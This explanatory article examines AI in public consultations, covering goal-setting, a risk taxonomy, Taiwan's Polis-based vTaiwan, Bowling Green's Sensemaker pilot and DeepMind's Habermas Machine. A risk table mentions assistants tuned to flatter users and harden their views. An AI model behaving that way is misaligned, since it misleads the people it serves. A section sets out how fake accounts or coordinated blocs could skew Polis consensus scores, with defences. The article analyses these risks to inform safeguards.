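# How people and AI systems make public decisions together: who sets the goals, how agreement is computed, and how the result can be manipulated

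## What it means for people and AI systems to decide together

AI-assisted public decision-making means using artificial intelligence at some point when a government consults its citizens, weighs what they say and settles on a policy. Much of it relies on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read and write ordinary language. Some of it uses older statistical methods, such as grouping people by how they vote on each other's statements.

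The practice is new. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, gathered 50 cases from 22 countries for its report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). The most common tools sorted large volumes of written comments, answered participants' questions or translated. Local governments ran most of the projects, and 32 of the 50 were pilots or one-offs, according to the report's risk chapter, *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation*. Another chapter, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, divides the tools into nine types, none of which makes the final decision in place of people.

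The software can have a significant effect on the outcome because much of any public decision happens before anyone votes.

### The steps of a public decision

A public decision has roughly five steps. Someone chooses the question, someone gathers views on it, and someone combines those views into a form that a council or minister can act on. An official or elected body then decides. Afterwards, someone has to explain and defend the result, and correct it if it goes wrong.

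Other papers divide the process differently. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard political science scheme that treats government as a loop of input, processing and feedback. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) covers only online discussion, which it divides into eliciting input, reflection, exchange and synthesis. Neither scheme treats choosing the question as a separate stage, although many problems start there.

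Suppose a town council wants a new traffic plan. An officer asks a chatbot to draft the consultation, and it produces the question "How can we reduce congestion on the high street?" Some residents speak their replies into a phone and software transcribes them, some write in Polish and software translates, and quite a few use an LLM to expand a short complaint into three polished paragraphs. By the closing date the council has 6,000 replies and two members of staff to read them, so an LLM sorts the replies into themes and writes a four-page summary. Another program simulates traffic under two plans, one that closes the high street to cars and one that installs new signals, and gives each a score. The councillors read the summary and the scores, then vote seven to four for the signals. A parent who wanted the closure writes in to ask why, and a chatbot drafts the reply.

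By the time the councillors vote, software has helped to shape the question, the replies, the summary and the scores, and each councillor has seen four pages of what 6,000 people wrote. All of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith or the software malfunctioning.

How much that matters depends on the step. At the combining step, Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people wrote themselves from AI that writes a consensus statement for them. They think writing the statement for people risks replacing deliberation. At the deciding step, the risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which the OECD traces partly to a belief that software is neutral. AI has least to offer at the last step. Fewer than one in three people in the OECD's 2023 trust survey expected their government to adopt an opinion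 expressed in a public consultation, and the OECD reports broad agreement in the literature that no AI tool can close the gap between consultation and decisions.

### Ends and means

One response to the town's story is that none of it matters as long as the public decides what it wants and whoever knows best works out how to get it. The idea is old, but the economist Robin Hanson gave it an unusually precise modern form, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". His *Futarchy* proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that betting markets then choose the policies.

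In the town's version of the scheme, the councillors define a score out of 100, which officials will calculate in five years' time from road injuries, journey times and air quality. Traders can buy two kinds of claim. Both pay out the score in pounds, one only if the council adopts the traffic plan and the other only if it rejects the plan. If a claim's condition isn't met, the trader gets a refund. Suppose the first claim trades at £64 and the second at £58. The prices then imply that the plan would raise the town's score by about six points, and under Hanson's rule a clear gap like this means the plan passes.

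Hanson argues that the traders can be trusted because people who know little about a policy either stay out of the market or lose their money and leave, while anyone who spots an error in the price can earn money by correcting it. He points out that betting markets have predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. Those markets forecast events that did not depend on their prices, which is an easier test than choosing between policies. Hanson describes futarchy as untried, and his fuller treatment, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), works through thirty-three design issues.

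The slogan does not require a market. An AI system could predict the effects of policies instead, and people would still choose the goals while the machine found ways to meet them. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because values and beliefs do not separate easily. The town example illustrates what he might mean.

Goal-setting means deciding what a collective decision is for. It includes choosing the question, the options and the weight of each aim. Officially the council did all of this, but others did some of it in at least three places.

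The wording of a consultation is chosen before residents respond, and it can define the problem for them. "How can we reduce congestion?" assumes that congestion is the problem, so a resident who thinks the problem is speeding has to dispute the question before she can answer it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw on decades of media research, which found that news coverage has only a modest effect through direct persuasion and a larger one through influencing which issues get attention and what counts as the problem. A chatbot that drafts a consultation could influence residents in the same way.

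Summarising the 6,000 replies also meant deciding whose interests count. Suppose twelve came from wheelchair users who can't use the proposed crossings. The summary could give them a heading, a footnote or nothing, and if it gave each view space in strict proportion to its numbers, they would get nothing. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had LLMs summarise them. It then asked another 4,500 people to write down their own view and rate a summary, including on how well it represented them. It used the ratings to train a small scoring model, and used that model to test 18 LLMs. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order in which opinions went in affected the result. The scoring model is imprecise, since its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, though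 the best general-purpose LLM managed only about 0.20. The LLMs tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. I would not use the study to rank suppliers, but it is enough evidence to reject the assumption that summarising is neutral.

The most consequential choice was how much weight to give journey times and safety, and it was not visible in the scores. Suppose the program marks both plans out of ten. Closing the street gets 4 for journey times and 9 for safety; the new signals get 8 and 6. If journey times carry 40 percent of the weight, the closure wins by 7.0 to 6.8. If they carry half, the signals win by 7.0 to 6.5, even though the forecasts are the same. If the officer left the weights at the supplier's default of half and half, the supplier in effect chose the signals and the councillors approved that choice.

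Hanson's answer is that elected representatives should set the weights openly and in advance. That would help the town, but it would not tell the councillors what the weights should be. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) notes that no established science does, and reports doubts about whether anyone should optimise a society for a single score. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats AI systems as social choice functions, which are rules that turn many people's preferences into one result, as a voting system does. On that view, somebody has already decided whose preferences count before a council switches the system on.

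### Manipulation, capture and opaque influence

The town's officer meant no harm. Other people might, and even without bad intent a decision can slip out of public control.

Manipulation means changing a collective result through false, planted or strategic input instead of open argument. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received phone calls in which an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to "save their vote" for November. The calls appeared to come from a local political official. Whoever was behind them was trying to use deception to change who voted in the primary.

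Capture is control of a public decision process by an interest that the process should regulate or serve impartially. That interest can be the technology's supplier. A ministry that buys an LLM to advise on policy also gets the supplier's rules about which topics the model will discuss and which requests it will refuse. If the ministry can't change those rules, or never thinks to, the supplier controls part of the process.

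Opaque influence is an effect on an official's decision that the public, and often the official, cannot see or trace. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with help from an opinionated language model shifted their stated views towards the model's. An adviser who drafts a minister's briefing with such a model could be influenced in a similar way, and the finished briefing would not show it.

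### How the 2026 overviews map the risks

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the most detailed account in a working draft dated March 2026. They list seven failure modes and consider whether better-behaved AI models would prevent each one. Often such models would not, because the harm comes from millions of individually acceptable outputs.

| Failure mode | What happens | Would better-behaved models help? |
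|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similar models, and the range of public arguments narrows | Partly, though current safety training contributes to it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants tuned to please harden each user's existing views | Partly, with less flattery in training |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap AI-written submissions outrun the staff who must read them | No |
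| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs far less to make than to check | Only at the margin |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how a decision came about | Partly; sheer volume and trade secrecy remain |
| Normative centralization | Governments that buy a model take on its developer's values | No; it arises when the model works as designed |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens' labour and cooperation less, so citizens lose leverage | No |

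Normative centralization is the bold claim that when a government buys frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, authority over values moves from elected officials to model developers. Developers alone write the "constitution" or specification that governs how a model handles sensitive subjects. Governments have depended on foreign infrastructure before, such as the SWIFT network for bank messages, but a country cut off from SWIFT knows that someone has cut it off. Because a model's values are built into the product, the buyer may never recognize them as pressure.

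The draft also concedes that buyers can often adjust a model through instructions or further training, that developers revise their constitutions under political and commercial pressure, and that a country with enough computing power can run and adapt a model whose weights are public. However, the chips come from a narrow supply chain, buyers tend to take the easiest product, and somebody still has to decide whose values go into the adapted version. The draft argues from how procurement works and gives no measured example of a government decision that came out differently because of a supplier's constitution. Its argument is most convincing when applied to defaults, which matter most where the buyer lacks the skill or the mandate to change them. The OECD finds that skills gaps are especially wide in local government, where most of its cases come from.

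The OECD groups the risks into five classes: ethical, operational, exclusion, public resistance and inaction. Exclusion affects people without good internet access and people whose language the models handle badly. It also includes the temptation to consult simulated citizens instead of real ones. Inaction has no counterpart among the seven failure modes. The OECD counts it as a risk because a government that refuses these tools may run smaller and poorer consultations, or none. This is a fair point about the town, because its two staff members would not have read 6,000 replies carefully.

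Enríquez and colleagues share some of that optimism but don't want LLMs closely involved in formal decisions. They warn of flattery, training bias and citizens who stop forming their own opinions, among other dangers. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, likewise accepts AI in participation only where it helps governments listen without replacing democratic judgment.

### Four questions for any case

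Broad maps of this kind are hard to apply to a particular council, agency or minister. Four plainer questions do more work:

1. Who set the goal? This includes whoever worded the question, limited the options or weighted the aims, and any supplier whose defaults nobody changed.
2. How did the process combine people's views? A vote count, a grouping program, a written summary and a prediction of what people would have said can all give different results from the same public.
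3. Where could someone bend the result? The weak point may be the input, the software, the contract or the official's own habits.
4. Who answers for it? There should be a person or body that can explain the decision, reverse it and lose something if it was wrong.

The eight cases are ordered from citizens' input to elected officials' use of AI: Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations, an experimental mediator called the Habermas Machine, digital twins of Brazilian citizens, the British government's Consult tool, mass emails to an air-quality board in Southern California, Albania's AI "minister" Diella, the SKAI system on the board of a Kazakh state fund, and a Swedish prime minister who consults chatbots.

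## Taiwan's vTaiwan: finding agreement by grouping votes

vTaiwan is a public consultation process that Taiwanese volunteers built to help their government write rules for the digital economy. It came out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament over a trade agreement with China. That December the government minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon organised by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a group of civic-minded programmers. She asked for volunteers to create a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy, according to Participedia, a catalogue of participation projects. vTaiwan was the result.

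g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* divides the process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. The early cases depended on getting everyone with a stake in an issue to turn up and agree, so that neither the press nor parliament could deny that a consensus existed. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became digital minister, found that this did not work for Uber. "For Uber we discovered that the vTaiwan existing process doesn't work," Tang said. In 2015 the volunteers took the Uber question to a much larger group of people, using a program called Polis.

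### The Uber consultation, step by step

By August 2015 Taiwan's highways department had fined Uber 243 times in less than a year, for a total of about US$1 million, for operating without proper registration, according to *Taiwan hits Uber with $1m in fines over nearly a year* (2015). The dispute centred on UberX, which let private drivers carry paying passengers in their own cars. In their prompt, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), the volunteers asked whether the service needed to follow the same laws as taxis and rental firms. They told people to begin each statement with "I feel" and not to write questions, and warned them that the exercise was not a head count.

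The fullest account comes from the people who make the software. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, report that the organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach everyone else. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. (g0v gives a figure of more than 4,000 participants.) Polis then worked as follows:

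1. A participant sees one short statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement. Someone who objects to it can vote against it or write a new one.
2. The software puts the votes in a matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people don't see every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It removes anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.
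3. With 98 statements, each person's opinions are a list of 98 numbers, which nobody can picture. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which people differ most and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the middle, so the software moves them back out. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would otherwise be.
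4. A clustering method called k-means puts people who are close together on the map into the same group. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated ones. To stop the picture from flickering, a new number has to win four times in a row before it replaces the old one.
5. The software ranks the statements, both by how well they distinguish each group and by how much agreement they get across all groups.

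After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained. Polis found two groups, one for Uber and one against it. The map's two axes accounted for 22 percent and 6.2 percent of the variation in the votes, so the map left out more than two thirds of that variation. Some of what it left out was probably noise, but a two-dimensional map can also hide real disagreements.

Both groups thought that safety was the top priority, that drivers should have liability insurance and that the government should regulate fairly. Responses also depended on how statements were worded. Members of the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues reasonably argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this.

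These steps use only the votes, so they don't require software that understands language. Polis could therefore work in Chinese without any changes. It also ranks statements that people wrote themselves, whereas the Habermas Machine, the next case, writes a statement for the group.

### How the consensus score works

If Polis ranked statements by total support, the larger group could win every time. It uses a score called group-informed consensus instead, which Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus". For each group, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement. It then multiplies the estimates together:

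score = the product, over all groups, of (1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme score. If a group has not voted on a statement, its score is one half, and a single agree vote gives two thirds instead of 100 percent. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score.

Take a conversation with a group of 300 people and a group of 100, in which everyone votes on two statements.

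| | Agrees in the group of 300 | Agrees in the group of 100 | Overall support | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 285 | 20 | 76% | 286/302 × 21/102 | 0.195 |
| Statement Y | 180 | 60 | 60% | 181/302 × 61/102 | 0.358 |

X is more popular, but Y ranks first because about 60 percent of each group accepts it. Polis can still list X among the statements that define the larger group, because members of that group are about 4.6 times as likely to agree with it as members of the smaller one.

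The formula's main advantage is that it gives the smaller group the same weight as the larger one, but it protects only the minorities that the clustering finds. The twelve wheelchair users among the town's 6,000 respondents would almost certainly not have formed their own group, so their objection to the crossings would have had no more weight than in a simple count. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80 percent support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from different conversations are not comparable.

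Other methods may serve people better than Polis. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries from different algorithms. People felt better represented by the summary from a social choice theory method than by the Polis summary.

### What the government did

In the prompt, the organisers promised only to ask the transport ministry to respond and then to decide whether to open the next stage. They used the Polis results to set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August 2015. Transport academics were among those present, according to the transcript on archive.tw (2015). Uber published its own analysis of the votes. On one safety statement, 81 percent of people who had used the service agreed, compared with 34 percent of those who hadn't. The company concluded that it needed to publicise its safety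 features.

The consultation had no legal force, and the dispute lasted about four more years. In November 2015 a court ruled that the ministry could not ban Uber outright, according to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017). By December 2016 the ministry held that Uber should use licensed taxi drivers and that the government did not need new laws for online services, Taipei Times (2016) reported. The legislature then raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, or about US$780,000, Fortune (2016) reported. Sixteen months after the vTaiwan meeting, Uber called this "a rushed decision, taken without consultation".

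Uber restarted in 2017 by working with rental-car companies. In 2019 the ministry moved to block this too by requiring rental cars to charge by the hour or day and return to the garage after each trip. About 5,000 drivers protested in Taipei. After a 60-day consultation, an official told Taipei Times (2019), "Our directive remains unchanged," and Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments. Uber eventually gave way and joined the government's "Multi Purpose Taxi" scheme, in which it supplies technology to taxi fleets.

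In a conversation on archive.tw, Tang credits the 2015 consultation with creating this new kind of taxi, which can charge more when demand is high. Tang says that under the same reform, taxis no longer have to be yellow, and rural care workers can form cooperatives and carry passengers.

Some of that credit seems fair. According to a Taipei Times (2016) editorial, the ministry's three main demands in late 2016 were that Uber accept regulation, pay tax and pay for insurance. All three resemble statements that had drawn broad support on Polis. But the ministry might have made the same demands anyway, because it was already challenging Uber in court over registration and tax.

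The harder question was whether Uber belonged in the same legal category as taxis. The two Polis groups had split over this, and the ministry settled it by making Uber work within the taxi system. A Taipei Times (2019) editorial argued that the unstated purpose of the 2019 rule was to exclude Uber and protect established fleets. A consensus ranking does little to settle such a question because it places divisive statements lower on the list, so someone still has to decide.

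vTaiwan could offer officials legitimacy, and they risked some embarrassment if they ignored a public agreement that a minister had asked for. This was sometimes enough to get them to act. By the end of February 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, and g0v says 80 percent of them led to "decisive government action". This is the project's own count, and it doesn't show how often the action matched what participants had agreed on.

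The evidence for vTaiwan as a working part of government comes mostly from those early years. Small and colleagues report that by 2021 Polis had become part of Join, a successor platform to which half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed. Gelauff lists a separate Taiwanese version of Polis that dates from 2023. In Gelauff's collection of Polis conversations, Slovakia has the most, with 22 of the 82 conversations whose country is known, and Taiwan is not in the top ten. The collection includes only data that organisers published, so it is weak evidence of how much Taiwan uses the method today.

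### Who sets the goal

Small and colleagues want Polis to shift the power to set the agenda from the convenor, the person or body that runs a conversation, to the participants. It partly does this, since participants write most of the statements. But the convenor still chooses the question, the invitation list and the opening statements, and decides which submissions other people see.

Gelauff's study of 119 conversations is the best evidence of how convenors use these powers. Convenors wrote a median of 23 "seed" statements before opening a conversation, to get the voting started, and they added more later in 61 percent of conversations. The votes don't suggest that convenors usually use seeds to manufacture agreement, although they could. Opening seeds won majority agreement less often than the statements participants wrote (70 percent compared with 84 percent).

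Moderators have more power. About half of the convenors whose policy is known used strict moderation, under which nobody sees a new statement until a moderator approves it. People who submit a statement never learn whether a moderator rejected it. If a moderator removes a statement after people have voted on it, the software ignores those votes when it forms the groups. In the Uber case, moderators removed about half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on "benevolent moderators".

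Gelauff's figures are mildly reassuring about this. Rejected statements attracted more passes than comparable ones but not significantly more disagreement, which looks more like tidying up than censorship. But this is an average, so it would not reveal a convenor who quietly removed one awkward proposal.

The developers of Polis also made choices that few participants will know about. The software always sorts participants into two to five groups, so it divides even a united public. Each time it updates the map, it starts from the previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the groups. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched the published number in only 70 of 112 conversations. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better, but the consensus score multiplies across groups, so a different grouping can put different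 statements at the top.

Polis also chooses which statement each person sees next, using a weighted draw that favours statements that are already popular. If two otherwise similar statements have ten votes each, and everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, the first is 121 times as likely to be drawn. A statement that a few early voters dislike may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it. This weighting did not exist at the time of the Uber consultation, and a bug disabled it between March 2025 and July 2026.

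### How to bend the score

Polis usually recognises a participant by a cookie, a small file in the web browser, so someone who clears their cookies or uses another device can count as a new participant.

The formula gives some fake votes much more effect than others. Suppose the supporters of statement X want it to overtake Y. Extra votes in the larger group would barely help, because 95 percent of its members already agree with X. So the supporters create 18 accounts that vote like members of the smaller group on most statements. After the software places them in that group, the accounts agree with X and disagree with Y, and X moves into first place. In a simple count, the same accounts would have raised X's support by one percentage point.

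Organised voting by real people can have the same effect. If a campaign persuades 28 members of the smaller group who accept Y to vote against it, Y falls just below X.

A small bloc can do more damage if it forms its own group. Suppose 40 newcomers vote alike on so many statements that the software treats them as a third group. If they all reject Y, Y's score falls almost to zero, even though the newcomers are only 9 percent of the participants.

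| What happens | Score of X | Score of Y | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 0.195 | 0.358 | Y |
| 18 fake accounts join the smaller group | 0.308 | 0.305 | X |
| 28 real members of the smaller group switch their vote on Y | 0.195 | 0.194 | X |
| A bloc of 40 forms a third group, backs X and rejects Y | 0.190 | 0.009 | X |

These numbers come from applying the formula with the original groups unchanged, not from observed attacks. In practice, new votes also change the map, so an attacker could not plan this precisely. The third-group attack is probably the hardest, because the bloc has to form a separate group on a map with only two dimensions. Polis reported more than two groups in 29 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure.

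*Quantifying and Mitigating Consensus Disparity in Social and Information Networks* (2025) argues that networks in general have a similar weakness, because opinions can look fairly well aligned while the consensus depends heavily on one group. Coordinated activity by that group can then shift the consensus.

There are several defences, but none is complete. The seven-vote minimum excludes fake accounts that cast fewer votes, but a typical participant casts seven votes in about a minute. Convenors can require people to log in, which makes fake accounts harder to create but also puts off some honest participants. They can also search the data for suspicious patterns. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations over concerns about the integrity of the votes, but this does not show how common cheating is, because a careful imitator would leave little trace. Small and colleagues list many limitations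 of Polis but report no test of it against fake accounts.

The surest protection against fake accounts is to choose the participants, though this means nobody else can take part. "We the People", an American project that began in September 2025, recruited about 2,500 people, drawn from every congressional district. The pollster Scott Rasmussen said in PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* that the overall sample was representative by age, race, party and education, among other things.

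Choosing participants doesn't stop them from voting strategically. Forbidding this completely would be odd, because a taxi union that tells its members how to vote is practicing ordinary politics. A more practical safeguard is to rank the statements again with two, three and four groups before announcing a consensus. If a proposal falls sharply in the ranking only when one small cluster counts as a group, officials should find out who is in that cluster. Gelauff recommends that convenors clean the data and run their own analysis after a conversation closes, and I would require both before a government uses the result.

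### Bowling Green and other recent cases

Polis has also been used outside Taiwan. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection had 33,547 participants and more than two million votes. It was run in 2018 by Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, to ask its early supporters what it should stand for. The median conversation had 332 participants and lasted 11 days. In 2022 Austria ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people alongside its national climate assembly. California's government launched its own programme, Engaged California, in 2025, and first consulted people affected by that January's Los Angeles wildfires.

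Bowling Green, Kentucky, added an LLM to the process. The surrounding Warren County had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and expects 233,000 by 2050, according to its long-term planning initiative, BG2050 (2026). County leaders wanted to know how people would like the area to change. Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting draws 23 people, 20 of whom "aren't happy".

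The online version, "What Could BG Be?", ran for about a month from 14 February 2025. Nearly 8,000 people took part and voted 1,034,868 times on 3,940 ideas, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*. Because the consultation covered the whole county, about one in twenty residents is a fairer measure of participation than the one in ten city residents often cited. Each idea received about 263 votes on average, which means only about one participant in thirty voted on it.

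The organisers collected no demographic information, so nobody knows how well these people represented the county. *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) reported that the organisers were trying to reach immigrants and rural residents, but they could not easily tell whether they had succeeded. By early March moderators had reduced about 5,500 submissions to fewer than 3,500, mainly by removing repetition.

The idea for the online consultation came partly from its suppliers. Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI* reports that Google's Jigsaw division and the non-profit behind Polis approached the consultancy already running the county's planning initiative. The project became the first public pilot of Sensemaker, a Jigsaw tool. A technology company therefore helped decide how the county would consult its residents, though that doesn't make the result suspect.

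Sensemaker runs on Google's Gemini model. It sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, measured the agreement on each and produced a public report in minutes, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas*. Google Cloud, the supplier, estimates in *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* that this saved 28 days of work. The tool adds a second stage of combining, in which an LLM groups the ideas and selects which to highlight. Readers can at least compare its summary with the votes on each statement, which isn't possible with Britain's Consult tool because the free-text replies it sorts have no votes attached.

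The county's planners did the next round of combining themselves, using a "Consensus Index" they built to measure how evenly support is spread across groups of voters. BG2050's *Community Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found strong support for protecting farmland, fixing drainage before building and adding more sidewalks. Residents tended to dislike the idea of branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital". The planners intend the analysis to inform the county's next comprehensive plan, not to replace deliberation.

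Meanwhile, eight groups of volunteers combined the votes with their own discussions, and the consultancy condensed their recommendations into nine priority initiatives, which went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. The list begins with telling the area's story consistently and attracting new kinds of talent. Neither walkability nor traffic appears in any of the nine headings, although walkability is described in the sentiment analysis as one of the clearest priorities in all the data. Both could fit under land use and infrastructure, and the comprehensive plan may yet give them more prominence. The volunteers, the consultancy and the county chose the nine initiatives, so they are the ones who can explain to residents why sidewalks aren't in the headings.

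## The Habermas Machine: an AI that writes the group's statement

The Habermas Machine is an experimental AI mediator that reads what each member of a small group thinks about a political question and writes a statement for the whole group to endorse. A team based mostly at Google DeepMind tested it in Britain in 2023. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Habermas also believed that political legitimacy depends on connecting citizens to open, continuous and reasoned debate (Chatterjee 2026, *Jürgen Habermas saw deliberation as democracy’s lifeblood*).

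Unlike Polis, the machine can draw on people's reasons as well as their votes, and it can propose a compromise that nobody in the group had thought of. The drawback is that software writes every word the group votes on.

### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five residents of the town consider whether the council should close the high street to cars. Under the procedure in the experiments, this would happen:

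1. Each resident spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average opinion in the experiments was 65 words long. The residents never talk to each other.
2. A language model, the writing model, reads all five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller prediction model uses each resident's opinion to estimate how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The software treats the five predicted rankings as ballots, counts them with a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winning draft. It runs steps 2 to 4 four times, which gives the group four statements to consider.
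5. The residents rank the four statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real ballots.
6. Each resident writes a private critique of the winner. The writing model reads the critiques along with the earlier material, and the software produces revised statements in the same way.
7. The residents rank the revised statements, then say whether they prefer the winning revision or the winner from step 5.

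One question takes about 15 minutes.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The writing model has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the prediction model has 1.4 billion. The team trained them on data from 2,473 earlier participants. The writing model learned from statements that people had rated highly. The team split people's rankings into pairs of statements and trained the prediction model to give a higher score to the one the person had preferred. If one statement scores a point higher than another for a particular resident, there is an estimated chance of about 73 percent that she prefers it.

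In each round, 60 of the 64 drafts lose a simulated election, and no resident reads them. If the model predicts a resident's preferences wrongly, she loses influence at a stage she can't see. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the machine's success in winning endorsement to the simulated elections. They also accept that the predictions may be worse for some people than for others, such as those who don't write in standard English, and suggest letting members see and correct them. The digital twins in the next case take this kind of prediction much further.

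*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that someone could prompt the same machine to bring out disagreement instead of consensus. Maximum approval was therefore a goal the researchers chose. They also chose the questions. They wrote 175 examples, used Chinchilla to generate 10,000 questions from them, and kept about 5,500 after removing, among others, those likely to provoke offensive comments.

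### A small election by hand

The Schulze method picks the winner in both the simulated and the real elections. Suppose the five residents rank four statements. Statement A backs a trial closure at weekends, B backs a permanent closure with exemptions, C backs new signals, and D backs no change for a year.

| Resident | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | A | B | C | D |
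| Omar | A | B | C | D |
| Ruth | B | C | D | A |
| Piotr | C | D | A | B |
| Sam | D | A | B | C |

The software first compares the statements two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each by four votes to one. A also beats C, B beats D and D beats A, each by three to two. A statement that beat all the others would win immediately, but here every statement loses to at least one other.

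To settle this, the method compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory. The chain from A to B to C to D has a strength of four, because each victory in it had four votes. The strongest chain from D back to A is D's direct victory, which had three. A therefore ranks above D, even though three of the five residents prefer D. The strongest chains from A to B and from A to C also have a strength of four, while the strongest chains from B and C back to A have a strength of three, so A wins.

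The team chose this method because it keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. That matters when one model writes all the drafts, since many will be similar.

The method can choose a statement that a large minority ranks last over one that everyone ranks highly, which matters more when the goal is common ground than in an ordinary election. If three residents instead ranked the statements A, B, C, D and the other two ranked them B, C, D, A, statement A would win every comparison by three to two. It would beat B, which everyone ranked first or second, even though two of the five residents ranked A last.

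*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin devised in the 1980s. It lets a coalition block a statement if the coalition's share of the group, plus the share of alternatives that all its members prefer to the statement, exceeds 100 percent. The two dissenting residents are 40 percent of the group, so to block A they must both prefer more than 60 percent of the statements to it. They prefer three out of four, so they can block it. The other three residents can't block B, because they prefer only one statement to it. B is the only statement that no coalition can block.

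Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable minority would have blocked. No real groups took part, so the result doesn't show how often this happened in the British experiments. A coalition's power to veto a statement also depends on what share of the drafts it prefers to that statement, so whoever supplies the model that writes the drafts still influences what a minority can block.

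The protection is weak for very small minorities. The town's twelve wheelchair users made up 0.2 percent of its 6,000 respondents, so they could block only a statement that they ranked below more than 99.8 percent of the alternatives. A crossing they can't use may matter far more to them than to anyone else, but neither rule takes that into account. Spang and Coeckelbergh made this objection in a letter to *Science*, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*.

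### What the 2023 experiments found

In total, 5,734 people in the UK took part. Later papers most often quote the result of a comparison with human mediators. The researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members then compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time.

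That is a modest lead over amateurs, and it covers only the writing of a first statement, because the human mediators had no critique phase. The machine's statements were longer (an average of 126 words, against 105), but members' stronger endorsement of them held up when the researchers corrected for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The machine's clearest practical advantage is speed, since it takes seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

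The evidence for the critique stage is stronger. Across three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might simply have been rewarding their own effort, so the researchers tested 50 more groups in which some revised statements ignored the critiques. Members ranked these statements below the ones that used the critiques.

The researchers also measured whether people changed their minds. Participants rated a plain proposition, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the discussions. Group agreement, the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, rose by about eight percentage points on average. If one person in a group of five switches sides to join a majority of three, the gap widens by 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups,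 the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

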